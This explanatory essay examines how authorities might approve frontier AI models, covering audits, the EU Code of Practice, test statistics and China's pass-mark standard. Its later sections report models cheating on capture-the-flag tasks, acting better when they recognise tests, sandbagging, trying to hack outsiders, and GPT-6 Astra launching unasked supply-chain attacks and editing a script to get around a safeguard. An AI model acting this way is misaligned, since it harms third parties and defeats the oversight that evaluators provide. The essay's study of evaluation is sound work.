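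The same commitment covers the developer's first request, to continue training, because the Code applies to development as well as sale. But the full assessment is required only before release. During training, the company may rely on lighter evaluations at the points it has chosen, unless they reveal something that calls for further assessment.

If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and assess the model again. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor inputs and outputs, or allow access only to users it has checked. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to break them.

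The company must also protect the model against theft. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders and for a private group comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Under the Code, insiders can include AI models, so the company must isolate models to reduce the risk that one copies out its own weights. These security measures don't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

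Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. The report includes all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation, so that others can see what the model did and not just its score.

Five samples are unlikely to reveal a rare failure. Suppose that in one run in a hundred, Model B enters a computer without permission and the automatic scoring misses it. Five random runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of including such a case, and it would take about 300 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would first have to suspect that five are too few.

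The company normally sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report is thus a notification, and silence from the AI Office is not approval. The company must update the report when something undermines its original reasoning, and every six months for its most capable models unless an exception applies.

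**External evaluation.** Outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, time and information from the company, unless the model is similar to an already assessed model and no more dangerous, or the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one way to search. In the second case, the company must count the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it may not retaliate if they publish unwelcome findings in keeping with its disclosure procedure.

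**Incident reporting.** A company must send its first report to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If Model B actually broke into a supplier's computers, the developer would probably have five days to report it. Companies must also look for incidents themselves, for example in press and police reports.

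The remaining commitments concern the organisation and its records. For instance, the executive who monitors risk must not also run the research or product work that creates it.

#### How definite the requirements are

Many of these requirements refer to the "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond what providers accept as best practice. This lets the Code avoid listing methods that may be obsolete within a year. A company may also use a different method if it can show that the result is at least as safe.

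The drawback is that two competent assessors may disagree about what the state of the art required on a given date. Fenton and Neil argue that both developers and assessors should know what counts as compliance, but only some of the Code's requirements make this clear. Anyone can check whether a report arrived within five days, but it takes judgement to decide whether an evaluation was state-of-the-art or a safety margin was "appropriate for the systemic risk".

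The quality of that judgement depends on who makes it. In a statement on the published chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but urged the European Commission to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and change its recruitment rules. They had written the chapter assuming it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the computation threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier. The Commission also expects that outside evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

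### What adherence to the Code earns

Signing the Code does not give a developer a presumption of conformity. The European Commission expressly distinguishes harmonised standards, which grant the presumption, from the Code, which is a temporary tool for demonstrating compliance until such standards exist. The business news service PYMNTS also reported in 2025 that signing would not bring the presumption. Commentators sometimes credit signatories with it anyway, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, does so in a footnote.

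The Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a straightforward way for signatories to demonstrate compliance, and it concentrates its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. It may also treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's one by one. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

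The AI Office also promised early signatories that, for the first year, it would not treat them as having broken their commitments merely because they had not yet implemented all of them, according to a European Commission Q&A. That period has now expired, and the Office enforces the duties in full from 2 August 2026.

The lack of a presumption of conformity would matter most in a dispute, where a signatory of the Code would have to show that it complies, with adherence as its main evidence. In practice the disadvantage may be small, since the Commission has declared the Code adequate and would find it awkward to fault a company for following it. The courts, however, make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, notes in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) that adherence to the copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright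 law, which national courts and the EU's Court of Justice interpret.

Even a full presumption would only determine who has to prove what to whom, and would not be evidence that Model B is safe. The authority could reasonably adopt such a rule to save time once it had other grounds to think the standard is sufficient, but for frontier models those grounds are still weak.

### Management-system certificates

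Unlike the Code, ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate. It is a 2023 international management-system standard for organisations that work with AI. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks, among other things, that it has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, reviews its own performance and corrects what goes wrong. The certificate covers the parts of the business that the company has chosen to include. For Model B, the auditor could establish that the developer has a procedure for assessing risks before release and that staff followed it. The auditor would not try to make Model B break into a network, and the standard sets no limit on how often the model may do so.

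A developer may hold such certificates, along with the older ones for information security, and still have had little outside scrutiny of the risks particular to frontier models. Brundage and colleagues observe that conventional security audits are mature and widely used, while assessments of AI-specific dangers, such as theft of model weights or attacks that make a model misbehave, are far less developed.

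### California's "trust but verify"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, also starts from the developer's own rules. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state trusts frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The reasoning is that legislators who set detailed rules early may entrench ones that do not work, but the public may come to harm if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose evidence now should help legislators write better rules later.

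SB 53 requires neither an outside audit nor a permit before release. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. To find against the developer of Model B, an official would have to show, for example, that the developer promised a security review of every training environment and skipped one. The law does not require anyone to find that Model B is safe, and a company that complies receives no certificate.

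This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. A framework that commits the developer to "robust testing" is much harder to break than one that names the tests and the scores that would stop a release. Singer and colleagues write that several choices will decide how California manages risk for years to come, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect the state to need more capacity for evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents, and they do not regard the law as final.

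New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### How much an audit can establish

Both the Code and SB 53 depend heavily on companies describing themselves truthfully. Brundage and colleagues propose *frontier AI auditing* to check whether they do. An independent auditor would receive confidential information, verify the company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

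The authors want the auditor to examine the whole company, because a sound finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an *abstraction error*. For example, an evaluator may correctly report that a model refuses dangerous requests, while the company's own staff use a version without the safeguards. Or the company may change the software around the model a week later, so that the report no longer describes the current product.

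Audits differ in how much the auditors see and how much they take on trust. One paper defines four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents, statements by the company | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
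| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews with staff | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data, authority to examine any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
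| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware, several audit teams, inspections at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 the authors thought that only the first level was achievable immediately, and that the second might be achievable by the middle of the year. They recommended the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth were not yet feasible, and they expected them in 2027 at the earliest, even with prompt investment.

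Suppose an auditor at the first level spends three weeks with Model B and reports no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyber-attacks. This is useful, but a more skilful team might have drawn out the capability. The auditor has also mostly accepted the developer's description of how it trained the model, and the developer's first request, to continue training, depends on that description.

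At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the developer's evaluations, reads a sample of the training logs, asks engineers whether they follow the written procedure, and checks that the model being audited is the one in service. These checks should reveal carelessness and selective reporting. They would probably miss an incident that the developer had deliberately kept out of its logs, as PIP's auditors missed its use of industrial silicone. Under the scheme, most concealment is detected only at the third level. Audits at that level were not available at the start of 2026, so an authority could not then have bought protection against a dishonest developer.

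Brundage and colleagues treat the level of assurance as separate from the choice of standard. A higher level makes the finding more reliable without making the requirement stricter, so an auditor could establish with near certainty that a developer has met a weak standard. They also observe that outside assessors now mostly measure what models can do instead of confirming what companies assert, partly because companies have seldom asserted anything specific enough to confirm.

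Conclusions also become outdated. The paper proposes that each one should state the model version, safeguards and other conditions it depends on, and that a certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes materially. It acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

Skilled staff are in shorter supply than funding. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people in total. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers access, independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues also want a programme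 to accredit auditors and a body to audit them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. According to Brundage and colleagues, financial auditing degenerated into rubber-stamping under such an arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and the bias need not be conscious. Evaluators of frontier AI also depend on the developer for access to its next model. Developers usually grant this access voluntarily, under a contract negotiated each time, so an evaluator with a damaging finding may fear losing access even if a charity funds the work.

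The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but lets the company choose them. It sets no fee level above which an evaluator counts as dependent. AEF-1 forbids the crudest form of influence, payment that depends on the result, but evaluators could still be swayed by the hope of another contract.

Older professions have stricter rules, and Brundage and colleagues propose adopting many of them. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, people who moved between a developer and an auditor would observe a cooling-off period, and audit firms would not depend heavily on a single client. Other fields typically limit income from one client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees.

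Frontier AI has too few companies for such a limit to work easily. A firm whose only income came from these audits would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected between 5 and 15 companies in all, so almost every audit firm would break the rule unless it also had other business. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that the limit may have to be higher. It also suggests that people other than the lead auditor should only have to disclose their shares in frontier companies, because many experts hold such shares and banning them all might leave too few auditors.

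Someone other than the developer could pay for audits, such as insurers, a fund administered by a regulator, large customers or the industry through a levy. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want an accurate assessment. However, an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe that would exceed that limit many times over. Under a levy, the auditor's fee would no longer depend on the client's goodwill, but somebody would still have to choose the auditor, and the developer would still control access unless a law changed that. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because evidence on the alternatives is limited, but they wanted to see progress towards a model by the end of 2026.

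Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and others for the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain from a larger market for audits. That does not make the proposal wrong, and few people outside such organisations know enough to write one. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, illustrates how small the circle is. By the time it appeared, three people who had written or advised on it had moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services.

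In Model B's case, the authority's simplest protection is to appoint the assessor itself, charge the developer for the assessment and make access a condition of approval. Government assessors would avoid the commercial conflict altogether, if the government can recruit them. If a developer then refused access without a good reason, the assessor could count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its books.

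The table sets out what each instrument would contribute to the developer's application.

| Instrument | Object assessed | Assessor | Yardstick | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk track | An AI system for a listed use or in a regulated product | The company itself or a notified body, depending on the use | The Act's requirements, usually through harmonised standards | A pass allows the CE mark and sale; without one the company may not sell |
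| AI Act, general-purpose track, through the Code of Practice | The model and the company's management of systemic risk | The company and outside evaluators; the AI Office monitors | The Code, with risk tiers that the company sets | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity; breaches of the Act can lead to fines or recall |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's AI management system | A certification body | The standard's requirements for policies and procedures | A certificate, or none; no permission to train or release |
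| California's SB 53 | The developer's framework, disclosures and conduct | State authorities | The Act and the developer's published framework | No certificate for a pass; civil penalties for violations |
| Frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose it | The company, its systems and its practices | An independent auditor | The company's claims and policies, regulation and industry best practice | A published conclusion with a level of assurance; no legal effect unless a law or contract provides one |

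## Approval by testing

The developer of Model B also offers test results showing no serious failure in thousands of tasks. The conclusions the authority can draw from them depend on how the evaluators chose the tasks and what they set out to measure.

Some tests, like the helmet drop test, compare a measurement with a fixed pass mark. Such a test for Model B might require the model to refuse at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests. A pass shows that Model B meets this requirement, but the score does not predict how many people will be harmed once customers use the model.

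Other tests estimate how often a system will fail in use. To produce the estimate, evaluators need trials that resemble real use, a definition of failure and an honest count of failures. The authority needs such an estimate to judge whether Model B's risk is acceptably low. The estimate requires far more trials than most people expect.

### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

A *failure-free trial* is one test, demand or hour of operation in which no failure of the defined kind occurred. Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*. It then gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability

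(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the probability of failure in each trial, is one in a thousand, the system will complete 100 trials without failing about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean record of 100 trials is weak evidence that *p* is lower. With 3,000 trials, the chance of a clean record drops to about 5 per cent. Evaluators who see 3,000 clean trials can therefore reject a failure probability of one in a thousand or more with 95 per cent confidence.

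To find the number of trials for any *p*, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. This gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

The table applies this to trials that last an hour each.

| Failure probability per hour to reject | Failure-free hours needed | Duration with one copy | Duration with 10,000 copies at once |
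|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 4 months | 1 hour |
| One in a million | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that at a 95 per cent confidence level, a system worse than the stated bound has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. People often misread this as a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough. An assessor who wants that probability must also say how likely the system was to be good enough before the tests, which requires other evidence.

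If one trial fails, evaluators need about 4.7/*p* trials in all, instead of 3/*p*, to support the same claim. A developer could cheat by testing new versions until one passes. If it puts 20 versions through 3,000 trials each, and every version has a failure probability of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one version completes its trials without a failure is about 64 per cent. The authority should therefore ask for the results of every test campaign, including those that the developer abandoned.

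The formula also implies that evaluators need three times as many failure-free trials as there will be uses over a given period, if the authority will accept at most one expected serious failure in that period. A successor with Model A's traffic of 1.8 billion conversations would need 5.4 billion failure-free test conversations to show that it meets this limit for its first six months.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

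Regulators have long wanted life-critical systems to fail with a probability of no more than about one in ten million to one in a billion per mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to confirm this by testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. Aircraft systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten at a time.

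The two NASA researchers then examined ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the repair history with a *reliability growth model*, which projects how the failure rate will fall as programmers remove more bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

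Redundancy is another way to shorten testing, but only if the redundant versions of a program fail independently, which testers cannot assume. Suppose separate teams write three versions, each of which fails on one input in a million, and the aircraft acts on the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs, and testers only have to measure each version separately. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Measuring coincident failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system.

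The same mistake is easy to make with AI safeguards. If Model B attempts a break-in once in 10,000 tasks and a monitoring model misses one attempt in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives one undetected attempt in 100 million tasks. This is valid only if the monitor misses no more than one in 10,000 of the attempts that Model B actually makes. Two models trained on similar data may well have the same blind spots.

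Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input. If an input arrives only once a month and testers can simulate each one in a tenth of a second, they can reach the target in about 16 days. Emergency systems that rarely have to act come closest to this. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He adds that in such a case a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that, for most critical software, assessors can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

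AI models are in some ways easier to test than aircraft computers, because a developer can start another copy within minutes. A million copies of Model B could complete 3 billion hours of tasks in about four months, if the developer had the chips. But people would also have to devise billions of realistic tasks and check what the model did in each. At one minute per check, 3 billion trials would take about 29,000 people a year. A claim of at most one failure in a million trials would need only about 3 million trials, which 29 people could check in a year. A test campaign of that size is large but feasible, so the number of trials is not always the obstacle for frontier AI.

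### The premises behind the arithmetic

The formula gives a valid estimate of risk in service only if four premises hold:

- **Representative trials.** Evaluators draw the trials from the *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions, with their frequencies, that the system meets in real use.
- **Independence.** The outcome of one trial does not change the chance of failure in another.
- **Recognisable failures.** Evaluators notice every failure that occurs.
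- **Same behaviour.** The system behaves under test as it will in service.

Engineers testing the software that shuts down a reactor, for example, can make a good case for all four. The software's inputs come from a known set of sensors, it starts afresh for each demand, and it either shuts the reactor down or does not. Evaluators of a frontier model have trouble making the case for any of the four.

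#### Representative trials

Nobody knows the operational profile of Model B before its release, since customers will find uses that the developer has not thought of. Attackers will also study the model and change their requests until one works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

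Even a very large test can miss a rare but dangerous situation. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads Model B to a password it has no permission to use, and it uses the password in 1 in 100 of those cases. It will then enter a system without permission once in a million tasks, on average. If the evaluators' tasks never include a stray password, 3 million clean trials provide no evidence about this failure.

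If the evaluators know about the danger, they can test for it with relatively few trials. About 300 clean trials, each with a stray password, would rule out a failure rate above one in 100 in that situation. Multiplying that rate by the situation's frequency in service, one in 10,000, gives a bound of one in a million. This method requires a list of dangerous situations and the frequency of each, which are easier to obtain for a reactor than for an agent that takes on arbitrary work.

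#### Independence

Salako and Zhao describe a model in which failures cluster, with one parameter for the overall failure probability and another for the chance that one failure follows another. Suppose a system fails in one trial in 1,000 on average, but after a failure the next trial also fails with a probability of 90 per cent. Failures then come in bursts separated by long quiet periods. The chance of 3,000 clean trials is 74 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if failures were independent, so evaluators would need about 30,000 clean trials to reach the confidence that 3,000 independent ones would give. In the extreme case, where the first outcome decides all the others, a million trials provide no more evidence than one.

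In a later paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) report that in some situations an assessor should have less confidence in a system after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. An assessor who doubts that the trials were independent can attribute a perfect record either to a reliable system or to trials that all fell in a single period when failures were unlikely. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely.

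Evaluators can start each test of a frontier model in a fresh session, which removes one source of dependence between results. But they often produce thousands of test questions by varying a few dozen templates or by asking another model to write them. A model that handles one variant of a question safely will probably handle the next one safely too, so 3,000 such questions may provide little more evidence than a few dozen independent trials.

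#### Recognisable failures

A false answer about chemistry can look as convincing as a correct one, and a security hole that an agent leaves in a program may go undiscovered for months. If evaluators notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 trials with no observed failures support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100, instead of one in 1,000.

Tests that score only the final result are especially likely to miss failures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one study used shortcuts or forbidden actions to get the string. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, and the lowest rate was 7.8 per cent, for Claude Mythos Preview.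 A program that checks only whether the string is correct would record many such runs as successes. To find out what happened, somebody has to examine the record of the model's steps, which is very long when an agent works for hours.

#### Same behaviour under test

Unlike a bicycle helmet, a language model may infer from odd details in a task that the situation is artificial. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) found that models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, less often when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning. A model may therefore do well on such a test partly because it recognizes it as one.

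The problem may be getting worse. NPR quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as saying that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. This is one insider's judgement, not a measurement, though he works for a company with an interest in trustworthy evaluations.

Suppose Model B recognises nine in ten tests as tests and behaves faultlessly in those. Only the remaining tenth provide evidence about its behaviour in service, so 3 million clean trials count as only 300,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no such evidence. The authority does not know what share of tests the model recognises and cannot find out simply by asking it.

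A model can also make the opposite mistake of taking a real situation for an exercise. In 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It gave them internet access, because a capable attacker would have that, and switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous behaviour. The models took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). For example, they tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. The researchers were not sure when a model understood that its actions were real. If it thought everything was fictional, the test may overstate how readily it would attack in service.

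The episode also shows that evaluators cannot always fix the problem by making tests more realistic. An agent with a real internet connection is harder to fool, but it can do real damage during the test.

### China's pass mark for generative AI

China has written a test with a fixed pass mark into a national standard. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and is aimed mainly at those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can use it when they register and evaluate such services.

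An appendix lists 31 risks. Some are political, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and others concern discrimination, business offences, personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The assessor asks the model questions drawn at random from banks that cover these risks and counts the results.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
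|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent in each |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The last row stops a developer from passing by making a model that refuses everything. The banks must be updated at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. After an important update, the provider must assess the service again.

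These rules meet Fenton and Neil's demand for clear requirements better than most of the EU's Code of Practice does. Two assessors may disagree about whether a particular answer is acceptable, but a system that gives 890 acceptable answers in 1,000 fails and one that gives 910 passes.

A service passes with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, so up to 100 may contain something from the list. Because the check uses a sample, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers on the question bank is exactly 90 per cent will pass about half the time, and one whose true rate is about 88 per cent will still pass about one time in 20. A pass therefore supports the claim that at least 88 per cent of the service's answers to questions like these are acceptable.

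The pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. For some of them, a bank of 2,000 questions needs to include only 20, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A service with no protection against one of these risks could fail all ten, still pass comfortably, and hold a correct certificate.

The result also does not measure how often ordinary users will see an unacceptable answer, because the questions are meant to provoke one and most people ask a chatbot about things such as recipes or spreadsheets. The standard does not estimate what share of ordinary conversations resemble the questions in the bank. If one in a thousand of Model A's 10 million daily conversations did, a 10 per cent failure rate would produce 1,000 unacceptable answers a day.

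A model that refuses 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse will answer one in 20. If the refusals are independent, a determined user who tries 14 such questions has a better than even chance of getting an answer. This may be tolerable if the answer is an insult, but not if it is instructions for making a nerve agent.

For Model B, the larger problem is that the test's list covers only the content of answers, while a serious failure can be an action, such as entering a supplier's computers. The standard would need other tests to cover agents like Model B.

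In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) mentions a survey of 144 other collections of safety questions. He notes that many cover very narrow topics and that many contain model-written questions, which can be unreliable. Fixed collections may also miss unforeseen harms, and skilled attackers may get around them, so he wants experts to attack the model as well. To limit the cost, he proposes reserving the most rigorous tests for models above a capability threshold or meant for high-risk uses.

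### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Evaluators can learn more from each question than whether the model passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, introduces a method for predicting failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test in which none occurred.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question 999 times and answer it the next time. Researchers call the chance of a bad answer to a given question its *elicitation probability*. Evaluators who ask each question once will almost certainly see only refusals, but by measuring elicitation probabilities they can see how close the model comes to failing and which questions are most likely to produce a bad answer.

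The forecast then works as follows:

1. Evaluators measure the elicitation probability of each question in a test of, say, 1,000 questions.
2. They take the ten questions with the highest probabilities.
3. They fit a line that describes how the highest probability grows with the number of questions.
4. They extend the line to the number of questions expected in service.

For example, suppose that the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 1,000, or 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its earlier value. Under the method, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst question in 10,000 would then have an exponent of −2.25, which is a probability of about 0.6 per cent. The worst in 100,000 would have an exponent of −1.69, or about 2 per cent, which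 is roughly 20 times the highest probability in the test of 1,000 questions.

The justification comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one that produces this line.

The researchers tested the method by having a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all settings, the method underestimated the highest probability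 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

Most of these checks used the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether any question would produce the keyword in more than half of attempts. They also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, using 100,000 sets of background instructions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two options may not match what it does as an agent.

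The most serious limitation for Model B is that Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment questions from the same source. They did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. The method therefore reduces the number of trials evaluators need but still assumes that the trials are representative. The researchers also tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and a tenfold error could turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. They expect the method to work for larger increases, but checking this would require millions or billions of questions.

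### The argument from inability

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties if their model is too weak to do the harm. Suppose skilled evaluators give Model A every useful tool, switch off its safeguards, and spend weeks trying to make it break into a company network. If it never gets close, the authority can treat it as safe in this respect whatever its inclinations, and need not estimate how often customers will ask for a break-in or how often the model would refuse.

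An argument that a model lacks a capability needs few trials, but it depends on how hard the evaluators tried to elicit that capability. This is why AISI switches off the classifiers and enables internet access. The argument also fails if the model deliberately underperformed, and the Code of Practice requires evaluators to guard against this.

Evaluators often have too little time for this. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release but received four. Under the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. An attacker with months to work may find something that a team missed in four days.

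Vanschoren points out that a model may score lower than frontier models on general tests and still help with a cyber-attack, so evaluators have to test for each harm specifically.

The argument that a model is unable to cause a given harm fails once the model becomes capable enough. An evaluator who sees Model B break into a realistic network even once can no longer report that it is unable to do so. The developer must then argue that the model will not do it in service or that the safeguards will stop it. Both claims are about how often something happens, so the authority must again rely on failure-free trials and their four premises. The most capable models therefore need the most statistical evidence, and they are also the most likely to recognise a test.

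The developer's request to continue training is particularly awkward because the training is meant to make Model B more capable, so a finding that the intermediate version cannot do something may be out of date within weeks. The evaluators would have to repeat their tests during training, and the authority would have to decide in advance which test result would stop it.

### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

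In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, would launch a *supply-chain attack* unasked while working as an agent on another task. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that others will install, for instance by hiding malicious code in a widely used open-source package.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The whole environment was simulated, including the targets, which lay outside the agent's permitted scope. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of its runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

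AISI's test shows that Astra, with its classifiers off, can carry out such an attack and sometimes does so unasked. OpenAI can therefore no longer use an inability argument for this harm. The 29 per cent figure is not the rate at which Astra attacks somebody in ordinary use, because AISI built a situation in which an attack was possible and useful. Most customers' tasks offer no such opportunity, and customers use the model with its classifiers on.

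Another simulation favoured Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that evaluators recorded 34 serious incidents for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If both models had the same number of tasks and the incidents were independent, such a gap would very rarely occur by chance. In one incident, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard. It also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

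Each model did better in one of the simulations, so these results alone don't show which is safer. Nobody can combine them into a single rate without knowing how often customers' tasks resemble each simulation. A developer who reported only the second simulation would mislead the authority, even if the report was accurate.

### What tests still do well

Evaluators make a modest but strong case for testing. Few claim that they can measure the risk of a frontier model in service. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say whether evaluations are sufficient at any given time, but that their results are among the industry's best evidence on safety.

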